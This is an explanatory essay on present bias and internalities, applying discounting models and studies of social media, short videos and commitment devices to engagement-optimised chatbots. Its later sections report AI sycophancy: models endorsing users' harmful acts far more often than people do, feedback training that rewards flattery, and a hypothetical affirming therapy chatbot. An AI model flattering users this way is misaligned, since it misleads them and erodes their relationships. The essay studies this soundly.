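# Hyperbolic discounting, self-control and the long-run harms of engagement-optimised AI assistants

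## What is an internality, and how does discounting the future create one?

An internality is a cost or benefit that a person's choice creates for their future self, and that the person gives too little weight to when choosing. The word mirrors the older term "externality", a cost or benefit that falls on somebody else.

Suppose a person opens a chatbot at ten in the evening, plans to stop at eleven, and is still chatting at one. The two extra hours harm nobody else, but the person will be tired when the alarm goes off at seven, and they knew this at ten. The conversation may have been worth the tiredness, in which case the plan was too strict and there is little to explain. But if the person would have rejected that trade at ten and would reject it again at seven, then at midnight they were giving the morning less weight than they give it at other times of day. The internality is the part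 of the harm to themselves that they ignored as a result.

Chatbots are a natural place to look for such costs because the reward of a conversation comes within seconds and most of the possible harms come later. One concern is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user more than the case warrants. Another is companion chatbots, which their makers design, or their users adopt, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Both could become more common through engagement optimisation, the practice of designing or training a product to raise use, which companies measure in time, messages or return visits. If people under-weight a later harm when they click, rate and return, data on those actions will understate it too. This prediction rests on a theory that economists and psychologists developed to explain saving, smoking and the behaviour of pigeons.

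### Discounting at a constant rate

Discounting the future means giving a later pleasure or pain less weight than the same one now. Economists usually assume that people discount exponentially, which means that each further period of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor, δ (delta), between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9 per year, 100 units of wellbeing count for 90 if they are one year away, 81 if they are two years away and about 73 if they are three years away.

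A constant discount factor keeps plans stable. If each year counts for 0.9 times as much as the year before, that ratio is the same now as it will be when next year arrives. Anyone who decides now how to divide something between next year and the year after will therefore still want the same division when next year comes. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that constant-rate discounting is the only kind with this property, provided that the discount on a date depends on how far off the date is. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne on 26 September. If the drinker values that date because it is a birthday, its weight stays the same as the summer passes, but if the weight depends on nearness, it rises as the day approaches, and the drinker may abandon a plan made in the spring.

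A constant discount rate describes real people poorly because small daily differences compound. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) considers somebody who cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. Over 365 days that compounds to a factor of 0.026, so the person would care nearly 40 times as much about now as about a year from now, and nobody does. A daily gap of 0.1% compounds to a believable 0.69 over the coming year, but the person must then also value the eighth year from now at only 0.69 of the seventh, which is implausible. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that any noticeable short-run impatience is therefore evidence against a constant rate.

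### A curve that is steep at first

Psychologists who studied how animals respond to delay settled on a different shape, the hyperbola:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is what the reward is worth now, A is its size, D is the delay, and k is a constant that sets how fast value falls as delay grows. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* credits the formula to the psychologist James Mazur.

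If k = 1 per day, a very steep rate that keeps the arithmetic easy, a reward of 10 today is worth 10 and a reward of 15 in two days is worth 15/3, or 5, so the person takes the 10. Ten days earlier, the 10 is worth 10/11, about 0.91, and the 15 is worth 15/13, about 1.15, so the person plans to wait for the 15. The preference flips three days before the smaller reward is due, when each is worth 2.5, even though the rewards have not changed and the person has learned nothing new about them.

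An exponential curve with one k for both rewards cannot produce that flip. With the k used for the hyperbola, 15 in two days is worth about 2 today, so the 10 is preferred. Ten days earlier, both values are smaller by the same factor, so the 10 is still preferred. An exponential model can produce the flip if the two rewards have different values of k, but it then needs two constants where the hyperbola needs one.

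Ainslie's *Specious Reward* (1975) brought the economists' problem and the psychologists' together. Strotz had drawn a discount curve that fell quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones, and Ainslie used that shape in a theory of impulsiveness. Much evidence for preference reversals has since accumulated. Ainslie later recounted that animals switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both draw near. People also switched when the reward was relief from a loud noise, or when it was money and the delays ran to weeks, months or years. They did not switch when experimenters paid them small sums over a single session.

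### Beta and delta

Hyperbolas are awkward to build models with, and most economists now use a simpler formula. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had devised it in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next. In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to conflict within one person and called it quasi-hyperbolic:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Uₜ is the combined value of the present and future as seen from period t. The small u's are the person's wellbeing in period t, in the next period, and so on. δ is the ordinary long-run discount factor. β (beta) represents present bias by applying one extra discount to everything after the present. If β = 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. If β = 0.7, later costs get 70% of the weight they would get in advance planning.

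Laibson plots the case of β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, where the weights on successive periods are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582. The weight falls by about two fifths between now and the next period, then by about 1% per period. Today, a person discounts the period after next by only a factor of δ relative to the next period. Once the next period becomes the present, that factor becomes βδ, and the person's choice between the two can reverse.

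*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of a person who can do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. In February, nearly everybody would choose the seven hours. On 1 April, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1, the eight later hours count as only 5.6, so the person puts the work off. O'Donoghue and Rabin called this pattern "present-biased preferences", a term now more widely used than "quasi-hyperbolic". By 2015 they suspected that the β–δ formula also described the psychology better than a true hyperbola, because almost all the inconsistency seemed to arise when people compared the present with any later time. They acknowledged that few studies had compared the two directly.

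### When a person overrules their own plan

Consider an act with an immediate benefit b and a delayed cost c, and set δ = 1 so that nothing else discounts the future. When the person plans ahead, benefit and cost both lie in the future. β shrinks them equally and so makes no difference to the comparison: the person wants to do the act only if b is greater than c. In the moment the benefit has its full weight and the cost does not, and the person acts if b is greater than βc. Between the two thresholds lies a zone of overuse:

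βc < b < c

With a δ below 1 and a cost that arrives one period later, δc replaces c on both sides.

Suppose two extra hours of chatting bring a benefit of b = 8, the resulting tiredness does harm of c = 10, and β = 0.7. At midnight the person counts the tiredness as only 7, which is less than 8, so they carry on. When planning at ten o'clock, the same person would have counted the full harm of 10 and seen a net loss of 2. At midnight the person leaves out 3 units of harm, the difference between 10 and 7.

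The 3 is the uncounted cost, and it stays at 3 however much or little the person enjoys the conversation. The 2 is the net damage, and it depends on the enjoyment a great deal:

| Benefit now (b) | Balance in the moment (b − 7) | Balance in advance (b − 10) | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | −4 | Stops at eleven and keeps to the plan |
| 8 | +1 | −2 | Carries on against the plan |
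| 12 | +5 | +2 | Carries on, and would have planned to |

The person under-weights the cost in every row and suffers for it only in the middle one. Somebody can be present-biased, use a product heavily, and still do nothing that their planning self would regret. (To call the −2 a loss is to judge by the planning self's lights, with β set to 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour that standard; it has critics.)

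Impatience on its own does not create the zone. Suppose a second person has β = 1 and δ = 0.7, and the tiredness is one period away. In the moment, this person also compares 8 with 7 and carries on. Earlier in the evening, both numbers are smaller by the same factor, so carrying on still looks better and the person never planned to stop at eleven. Cheung (2024) writes in an encyclopedia entry that an impatient exponential discounter prefers the smaller, sooner reward at every date. On the standard view this is not an error, even if the person is tired in the mornings. The two people leave identical usage records and only their plans distinguish them, so evidence of an internality has to include something the person chose, or said they wanted, ahead of time.

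Present bias also makes people do too little of some things that take effort now and bring benefits later, such as mowing a lawn or writing a paper. A person with β = 0.7 will put off 8 units of effort that would bring 10 units of later benefit, because they value that benefit at only 7.

### Knowing one's own weakness

Two people with the same β can differ in what they expect of themselves. A naive person does not foresee that they will still be present-biased later, so at eleven they believe they will stop after the next reply. A sophisticated person knows that at half past eleven they will feel the same as they do now. Most people probably fall in between, knowing about the bias but underestimating it. O'Donoghue and Rabin point to people who predict hundreds of times that they will start the diet tomorrow. Neither an exponential discounter nor a fully sophisticated person would keep making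 that prediction.

In this theory, only people who are at least a little sophisticated have a reason to want a commitment device, a limit they place on their own later choices. Strotz took his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, and gave up the interest, for that sort of reason. Laibson's "golden eggs" are assets such as pensions and houses, which pay off over the long run and are hard to draw on impulsively. New financial products that give people easier access to their savings can therefore leave them worse off. Strotz wondered why precommitment was not far more common. He thought the reason was uncertainty, since people who do not know what they will want, or what opportunities will turn up, also value keeping their options open.

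Commitments are weaker evidence than they seem that people are aware of their self-control problems. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of a shopper who keeps buying snacks in small, expensive packets. The shopper may distrust themselves with a large bag at home, or may wrongly predict each week that they won't want many snacks.

Self-knowledge does not always help. Suppose a person can take a treat on one of four evenings, that it is worth 10, 13, 17 or 22 on successive evenings, and that β = 0.7. The planning self would wait for the 22. A naive person intends to wait too, but takes the 17 on the third evening because the 22 is then discounted to 15.4. A sophisticated person foresees that lapse, so on the second evening they would compare 13 with a discounted 17, which is 11.9, and take the 13. They foresee this as well, so on the first evening they compare 10 with a discounted 13, which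 is 9.1, and take the 10. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that sophistication brings the lapse forward when rewards are immediate and no commitment is available. When costs are immediate, sophistication helps, because the person knows they would put the task off again tomorrow.

The discussion so far assumes that a temptation does no harm to a person who resists it. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, drop that assumption in a model of junior researchers who can hand their work to an AI agent. Resisting takes effort, which lowers the person's welfare in proportion to the square of the gap between the best immediate payoff available and the one they accept. If a gap of 3 units lowers welfare by 0.9, a gap of 6 lowers it by 3.6. A tempting tool can therefore harm someone who never uses it, which cannot happen in the beta-delta model. A company could not find this harm in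 its usage data, because that person would not appear in the data.

### Where the word comes from

The term "internality" goes back at least to *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993), and it covered more than present bias from the start. The paper describes a "within-person externality", which arises when a person ignores or under-weights a consequence of their own behaviour for themselves. The person may be unaware of the consequence, may know about it but not see what to do, or may dismiss it because it is delayed or obscure. Discounting is involved only in the third case.

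Their example is a diner offered free hamburger and free caviar. Caviar becomes less enjoyable if eaten often, while hamburger is assumed not to. A far-sighted diner rations the caviar. A diner who simply picks whatever tastes better today keeps choosing caviar until it is no more enjoyable than hamburger, and so loses a pleasure that could have lasted. Herrnstein and colleagues call this way of choosing "melioration". Economists have since named a closely related mistake "projection bias", which means choosing as if one's future tastes will be like today's. In another example, a workaholic neglects family and friends, which makes time with them less pleasant and work more appealing by comparison, so the neglect reinforces the habit.

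Even very short delays can create an internality, as an earlier experiment recounted in the 1993 paper shows. Volunteers had ten minutes to press either of two keys as often as they could, earning two cents per press. The wait for the next turn was always two seconds shorter after key 1 than after key 2, but the wait after either key grew with the share of key-1 presses in the last ten. The best strategy was to press only key 2. None of the 17 volunteers did so, all but one pressed key 1 more often, and over 40% of them pressed it at least nine times in ten. Pressing only key 1 earned 67% of the possible total. In such a short session, a dislike of waiting for the money is very unlikely to be the only reason for these choices. Nobody had told the volunteers how the waits worked, so many had probably not noticed that pressing key 1 lengthened later waits. But in the new experiments of 1993,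 explicit instructions on how to earn the most only partly corrected the problem.

Herrnstein and colleagues put a weight μ (mu) on the later effects of a choice, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means counting them in full. β is a similar weight, but it covers only the neglect caused by delay. A person with a β of 1 can therefore still impose an internality on themselves because they don't know about the later effects.

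The best-known application of the idea is to cigarettes. In 1988, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that addiction could be rational: smokers know that a cigarette today raises the craving tomorrow, and smoke because they judge it worthwhile anyway. In *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), Gruber and Köszegi tested whether smokers look ahead, using increases in American state cigarette taxes that legislatures had passed but that had not yet taken effect. Smoking fell before the increases took effect, so smokers do look ahead. Gruber and Köszegi then replaced the preferences in Becker and Murphy's model with Laibson's present-biased ones. They found that smokers with these preferences would also respond to future prices, and so similarly that the data could not distinguish the two models.

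Under the time-consistent model, only the harm smokers do to others justifies a tax, while under the present-biased model the harm they do to themselves counts as well. Gruber and Köszegi put smokers' harm to themselves at about $30 a pack using standard values of a life, 100 times the estimated harm to others. Behaviour that looks deliberate, even far-sighted, can therefore involve a large internality. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) later applied to phones the same combination of habit formation, in which use today raises the desire to use tomorrow, and a self-control problem, in which people use more today than they would have chosen in advance.

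### How large is beta?

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies. They estimated β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting. For other rewards, they estimated it at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and found no sign of selective reporting. Present bias in experiments with real effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as actual consumption.

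These differences are big enough to change what the person does at midnight. With β at 0.938, tomorrow's tiredness of 10 counts for 9.38, more than the conversation's value of 8, so the person goes to bed. With β at 0.75, the tiredness counts for 7.5 and they stay up. At 0.857, the top of the interval for non-monetary rewards, it counts for 8.57 and they go to bed.

The money figure is an unreliable guide to temptation because discounting applies to wellbeing, and a payment adds to wellbeing only when somebody spends it. O'Donoghue and Rabin explain that a person who can borrow or draw on savings should take whichever payment is worth more and spend when they like, so the choice reveals little about how strongly they favour the present. They cite an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger in which participants made choices about both money and unpleasant work, and showed present bias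 only for the work.

The gap in present bias between money and other rewards may still be narrower than the pooled figures suggest. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, examined 220 estimates from 28 articles that used one experimental method. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely, mainly with the type of reward. The effect of reward type weakened after a correction for selective reporting. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, found strong present bias for both money and food among 697 low-income Chinese high-school students. For teenagers with little cash, a payment today may mean consumption today, which would fit O'Donoghue and Rabin's explanation. But the students' choices over money predicted their behaviour outside the experiment better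 than their choices over food did.

In that study, students' biases for money and food were only moderately correlated, so β does not look like a fixed trait that could be measured with snacks and applied to chatbots. The length of a "period" matters too. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that if a month's data reflect thirty daily decisions, each with a small bias, a model that treats the month as one decision will make the person look extremely impatient. Someone using a chatbot between eleven and one may likewise decide dozens of times to send just one more message.

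## What has the model shown about social media and phones?

Choices about money, food and tedious work are a poor guide to how often people depart from their plans when using a screen, so several economists have measured this directly. The most complete attempt is an experiment that Allcott and colleagues ran between March and July 2020. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Each installed an Android app that checked every five seconds which app they had open. The study concentrated on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 of the 333 minutes a day that participants spent on their phones. At the start, 42% thought they used their phone the right amount, and nearly all the others thought they used it too much.

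### A payment and a limit

A random quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use of the six apps over three weeks. During those weeks, they used the apps for 56 minutes a day (39%) less than the control group. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. Because the effect outlasted the payments, Allcott and colleagues interpret it as habit formation, though they note that it could have other causes, such as online friendships that lapsed during the paid weeks.

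Participants learned about the payments three weeks ahead, which allowed a test of projection bias. Anyone who takes their habit into account should start cutting down early, because a weaker habit makes the paid reductions easier. In the model, fully forward-looking people would have cut their use by 16 minutes a day before the payments began. Participants cut it by only 2 minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period, though they cut it by more in the first half, perhaps because a survey had just told them about the bonus. Yet they forecast about correctly how much less they would use the apps after the payments ended, so they knew about the habit but didn't act on that knowledge.

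Separately, a random 60% of participants received a tool for setting daily time limits on any app. A new limit took effect only the next day, so people were restricting their future use. Once they reached a limit, most of them either had to wait up to 20 minutes to extend it or could not extend it at all. Participants received no reward for using the tool, but 89% set a limit tight enough to restrict their use at some point, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks. Use of the six apps fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. About 12 of those minutes went to other apps on the same phone.

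Allcott and colleagues treat the effect of this commitment device as a measure of self-control problems. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, and 58% would give up some money to keep it.

The experiment tested for naivety by asking people to predict their own use. The surveys reminded them how much they had used the apps recently and offered money for an accurate forecast. The control group still guessed too low by about 6 minutes a day, but that was only 4% of their use, so they mostly knew how much they would use the apps.

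### From 16% to 31%

The study's main result is that self-control problems cause 31% of use. This is about twice the fall that the limits produced, and the difference comes from the model. Allcott and colleagues represent temptation as an amount of money per hour instead of using β. A person adds this amount to the value of using an app in the moment but leaves it out when planning. The predictions are similar to those of the beta-delta model, and the amount is easier to estimate.

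The estimate of temptation is the hourly charge that would have reduced use as much as the limits did. The bonus of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, so reducing daily use by a full hour would take a charge of about $2.68 an hour. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks, which at the same rate is equivalent to a charge of $1.09 an hour.

Habit then enlarges the effect. The speed at which the bonus effect faded implies that each lasting extra minute of daily use creates a desire for about another 0.49 of a minute. That extra use feeds the habit in turn, and the total effect of removing temptation for good is:

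24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

The 48 minutes are 31% of the 153 minutes that people started with. About half of the 48 minutes showed up in the experiment, and the rest is extrapolated. The extrapolation assumes that demand is a straight line, that habits fade at a constant rate, and that the limits removed temptation completely. The last assumption is cautious, since people often extended their limits. Most of the alternative assumptions that Allcott and colleagues tried gave a larger figure.

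One result fits the model badly. If habit amplifies temptation, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as the habit weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. Until someone runs a longer experiment, 16% is the safer estimate.

In a policy brief of June 2026, Allcott and colleagues restate the 31% estimate and give reasons to treat it with caution. The experiment began in the first months of the pandemic, before short videos had spread across social media. The participants were volunteers, although reweighting them to resemble the American population raises the estimate. The surveys guided people through setting their limits, and the tool would probably have had less effect without that guidance. Nobody under 18 took part.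 Participants also varied widely, with self-control problems accounting for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The harm from overuse on this scale can still be modest, and people who use a product more than they planned to may be glad that it exists. The first minute beyond a person's plan is almost worth having, and the last falls short by $1.09 an hour, so the average shortfall is about 55 cents an hour. For 24 extra minutes a day, that comes to 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, which is close to the $4.20 that people would give up for the tool. Across 254 million American users, it is about $20.3 billion a year. The brief compares this with estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to their American users.

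The effects on wellbeing were small too. The bonus raised an overall index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Neither the bonus nor the limits detectably changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

### One more minute

In the beta-delta model, the "present" is one period, and the modeller chooses its length. Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, tried to estimate how long the present lasts and argued that this length explains the pull of short videos.

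Suppose that a minute of watching is worth −6 to a viewer, because they would rather be doing something else. Temptation adds 10 to each of the next two minutes and nothing to later ones. A one-minute clip then looks worth −6 + 10 = 4, so the viewer starts watching and plans to stop after two clips. But when the second clip begins, the third falls within the next two minutes and is now tempting too. The same thing happens with each later clip, so the viewer never stops. If the clips last four minutes, each looks worth 4 × (−6) + 2 × 10 = −4, and the viewer doesn't start. Short clips do harm in this model because each decision to watch covers only tempting minutes. The viewer also has to be naive, since someone who foresaw how long they would watch might not start.

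Bao's evidence comes from an American platform that sells serial dramas in one-minute episodes. The most popular drama had 80 episodes. The first nine were free, and viewers bought tokens to unlock the rest. The smallest package cost $4.99 and unlocked about seven episodes, while $29.99 bought enough tokens for the whole series. Unlocking the series with the smallest packages cost about $50. More than three quarters of the 11,512 viewers never paid. Bao inferred how long paying viewers meant to watch from the packages they chose. The average was 28 minutes, but they watched for 51, which is 82% more.

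Nobody asked these viewers what they intended, and a small package is also a sensible way to try out a drama. To address this, in the slides for a later talk, also titled *Just One More Clip*, Bao (2026) calculated how much viewers would have saved by replacing one $4.99 purchase with a $9.99 one. Before episode 40, the switch would have cost them money on average, so buying small was reasonable. Between episodes 40 and 70, when they knew the drama well, it would have saved them between 20 cents and $2.62. This is better evidence of a self-control problem, but it comes from only about 250 cases.

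The slides also compare 353 dramas, with an average completion rate of 11.4%. Each extra minute of episode length was associated with a completion rate about 2.4 percentage points lower. Episode length may not be the cause, since producers may write short-episode dramas differently.

The estimates have changed with the model. In 2025 Bao estimated that temptation lasted 6.6 minutes on average. The newest abstract, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), gives 11.2 minutes. In the 2025 version, the average viewer gained 21 cents from the drama. In the slides of May 2026, when the model also allowed for viewers learning whether they liked the drama, the average viewer lost 25 cents. Episode length was only part of the problem, since seven-minute episodes reduced the loss from temptation by 17% in the 2025 simulations.

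A chatbot turn resembles a one-minute episode in some ways. Reading a reply usually takes much less than 6.6 minutes, and the user then decides whether to continue. If the next exchange is tempting, a user who intends to stop soon could keep putting it off for hours.

But a feed plays the next clip by itself, whereas a chatbot user normally has to write something, and present bias makes people put off immediate effort. Many conversations also end naturally, as when someone gets the recipe they wanted and leaves. The comparison fits best when each reply gives the user a reason to continue, as in role-play with a companion chatbot or when an assistant ends every answer with a new offer. Even then, people may continue more because of the story than because of the length of the turns, since Bao's dramas are full of plot twists. If short turns are the cause, people should overrun their plans more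 in quick exchanges than when the same chatbot gives the same material in one long answer.

### Does wanting a limit prove overuse?

Allcott and colleagues infer a self-control problem largely from people's willingness to restrict themselves. That willingness varies a great deal with the setting. Acland and Chow (2018), in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, offered players of an online game a way to limit their play, and about 25% used it. Those who did had been playing longer and more often than the others, as one would expect if they had a self-control problem.

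Offering the limits made sessions 2.8% shorter and 6.1% less frequent, but players stayed with the game for 5.5% more weeks. Together, these changes would leave total play only about 4% lower. In *Demand for Commitment in Online Gaming*, Acland and Chow suggest that limits made the game more rewarding, in which case a company might lose little by offering them. It is harder to tell whether the players were better off. Acland and Chow say that a large-scale experiment of this kind can measure only game-playing statistics.

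Some people pay for limits they do not need. In *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, Ek and Samahita (2022) gave 409 Americans a dull transcription task that paid 50 cents per correct answer, with YouTube videos popping up between the items. Participants could offer up to a dollar to have the videos removed, and 40% offered something. A lottery left nearly all of them facing the videos anyway, so Ek and Samahita could compare what people would have paid with what the videos cost them. About 17% had overestimated their need for protection and 24% had underestimated it. The overestimators had expected the videos to slow them down but did rather well. The financial losses from underestimating were nearly five times those from overestimating.

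That ratio depends on a correction for practice, which made people transcribe faster the second time. Ek and Samahita had not planned the correction, and they based it on the 26 participants who avoided the videos. Without it, overestimators outnumber underestimators by 22% to 9%, and the losses are about equal. An earlier laboratory version of the experiment, in the Czech Republic, also found more overestimators. The published paper, *Too much commitment?* (Ek and Samahita, 2023), still concludes that too little commitment is the bigger problem. The evidence that both errors exist is stronger than the evidence about their relative size.

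A person may also want a temptation removed even if they fully expect to resist it, because resisting is tiring. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, designed an experiment to find such people by tempting participants with a story they could read during a tedious task. Such people want a limit because resisting takes real effort, as in Fudenberg and Levine's model, and not because they overuse anything. People who do need a limit may choose a bad one. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered low-income savers an account that let them set their own penalty for missing a payment. 55% defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set penalties too weak to change their behaviour.

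Allcott and colleagues partly answer these doubts. They acknowledge work by Mariana Carrera and others showing that people sometimes accept a commitment out of confusion or to please the experimenter. But their own participants kept their limits for weeks, and those who set tighter limits tended to report more signs of addiction. The bonus offers a second check. When choosing between the bonus and a fixed payment, 24% said they wanted the bonus as an incentive to use their phone less, even if it might earn them less money. These choices gave larger estimates of temptation than the limits did.

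Low demand for limits does not prove that people have no self-control problems either. Only about 5% of the people who completed the first survey were already using an app to limit their phone use, but someone fully naive about their self-control problems would never look for one.

### From a feed to a conversation

The combination of habit and temptation could apply to any product that people return to daily, including a chatbot. The numbers are less likely to carry over to other products, because the doubling from 24 minutes to 48 depends on how quickly habits formed and faded for six particular apps. A chatbot that somebody uses for tax questions may create hardly any habit.

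Time is also a weaker measure of harm in a conversation. These studies of feeds, dramas and games measure whether people spend longer than they planned. Someone who plans to use a chatbot for twenty minutes and stops on time has not overused it, even if it told them that a bad business idea was brilliant. A time limit would not reveal or prevent that harm. A three-hour session, on the other hand, may be productive.

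In one respect, chatbots should be easier to study than social media. Allcott and colleagues point out that people may stay on social media because everyone else is there, and may wish the whole platform would disappear. Their wish to use it less is then partly about other people's use. Other people's use matters less in a private conversation with a chatbot, so a wish to cut down would be clearer evidence of a conflict within one person.

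The June 2026 brief also distinguishes two kinds of feature that raise use. Some make a product more enjoyable, so that people planning ahead would allow themselves more of it, while others make people want to restrict their future use. A chatbot's memory of past conversations could be either kind. A company that saw return visits rise after adding it could not tell which without finding out whether users, choosing in advance, would turn the feature off.

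## Why would an AI assistant be built to please the user of the moment?

A company can make its product worse for people while sincerely trying to please them, if it can observe only their behaviour. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model how this could happen on a social media platform. They assume that the platform cares only about its users' welfare, not profit. Since it cannot observe welfare, it measures how long people stay and takes longer visits to mean happier users.

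### Two ways to lengthen a visit

In the model, a user looks at items such as posts or videos one after another. Kleinberg and colleagues divide the user's mind into system 1, which is impulsive and reacts only to the current item, and system 2, which looks ahead, like the planning self. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability p, and if it does, the user goes on to the next item without thinking about it. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

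While system 2 is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more, so its interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. The user would then like to leave, but can do so only after an item that fails to appeal to system 1. On average this adds p/(1 − p) items, which bring no benefit and still cost W each:

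Length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, as with potato chips. If v = 1.5 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
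| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that tested the second and third kinds of content would see the same rise from 10 items to 14, although one raises the user's benefit to 7 and the other cuts it to 1. If the platform kept raising p, visits would lengthen until they were worth nothing to the user, who would then quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

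Moreishness can also come with real value. Suppose that v rises by 0.4 for each unit of p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, visits get longer and the net benefit grows from 5 to 6. Beyond 0.5, visits keep getting longer but the net benefit falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9. Similarly, a little warmth could improve a chatbot's help, while a lot could mainly make the conversation hard to leave. A company that looked only at the length of conversations would not know when adding more warmth had begun to reduce the benefit to users.

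The user in this model is sophisticated and never makes a visit that would do net harm. A naive user who underestimated p could keep coming back to a product that left them worse off.

### The cost of steering

Users can also influence what they are shown by ignoring what they don't want to see more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asked how far ahead users must look for this to be worthwhile. In this version, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 determines for how long. An algorithm chooses between two kinds of content to maximise engagement. One kind is more tempting and holds everybody for longer, but some users get more value from the other. These users can steer the algorithm by refusing the tempting content, but they give up the smaller reward it would have brought each time.

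The hardest case arises when most other users are happy with the tempting content, so that the algorithm offers it by default. Refusing then pays only for a user whose planning horizon, measured in interactions, is longer than:

r_b / (r_b − r_a)

Here r_b is the reward from the better content and r_a is the reward from the tempting content. If r_b is 10 and r_a is 8, the user has to look more than 5 interactions ahead. If r_a is 9, the user has to look more than 10 ahead, because there is less to gain from steering. Users with shorter horizons accept what the algorithm offers, and it keeps offering the same content.

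A button for signalling disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose the rewards are 10 and 8, the tempting content holds people for twice as long, and pressing the button lowers the user's payoff by 1. The required horizon then falls from 5 interactions to 3.5.

One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot with an affirming mode that keeps people talking while delaying their progress. A client who knew this could steer the chatbot towards something more useful. But Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them, and a client who mistakes constant affirmation for good therapy has no reason to steer it.

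### How a thumbs-up changes a model

Many chatbots have buttons that let users approve or disapprove of a response, and companies use these ratings in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Developers start with a model trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the training system scores them, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

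OpenAI also uses immediate feedback just before a launch. It gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns with those for the old model. A tendency to please can therefore develop during training, or survive the trial because users liked it.

Usage patterns and ratings could mislead a company for different reasons. Returning to the assistant or chatting for another hour is a choice with a benefit now and perhaps a harm later, so present bias applies to it directly. A thumbs-up records a judgement, and the user gives up nothing later by pressing one button instead of the other, so the present-bias parameter β has no obvious role in that decision.

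Ratings can still go wrong through poor foresight. Suppose a chatbot helps someone write an angry message to their sister, and they rate the draft highly before sending it, not realising that it will start a year-long feud. Planning a day ahead would not have prevented the mistake, but the harm would still count as an internality in Herrnstein and colleagues' broad sense. Some ratings may lie in between, if people rate an answer to express how it made them feel.

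### What people approve of

The best evidence that people reward flattery comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed users' past or proposed actions. The prompts included ordinary requests for advice, statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and they sided with the Reddit posters in 51% of cases.

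Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested the effects. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to do one or the other. After sycophantic replies, people were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 10% in the live chats and by 21% and 28% in the two experiments with imagined disputes. They also rated the sycophantic responses 9–15% higher for quality, and their stated likelihood of coming back with similar questions was 13% higher.

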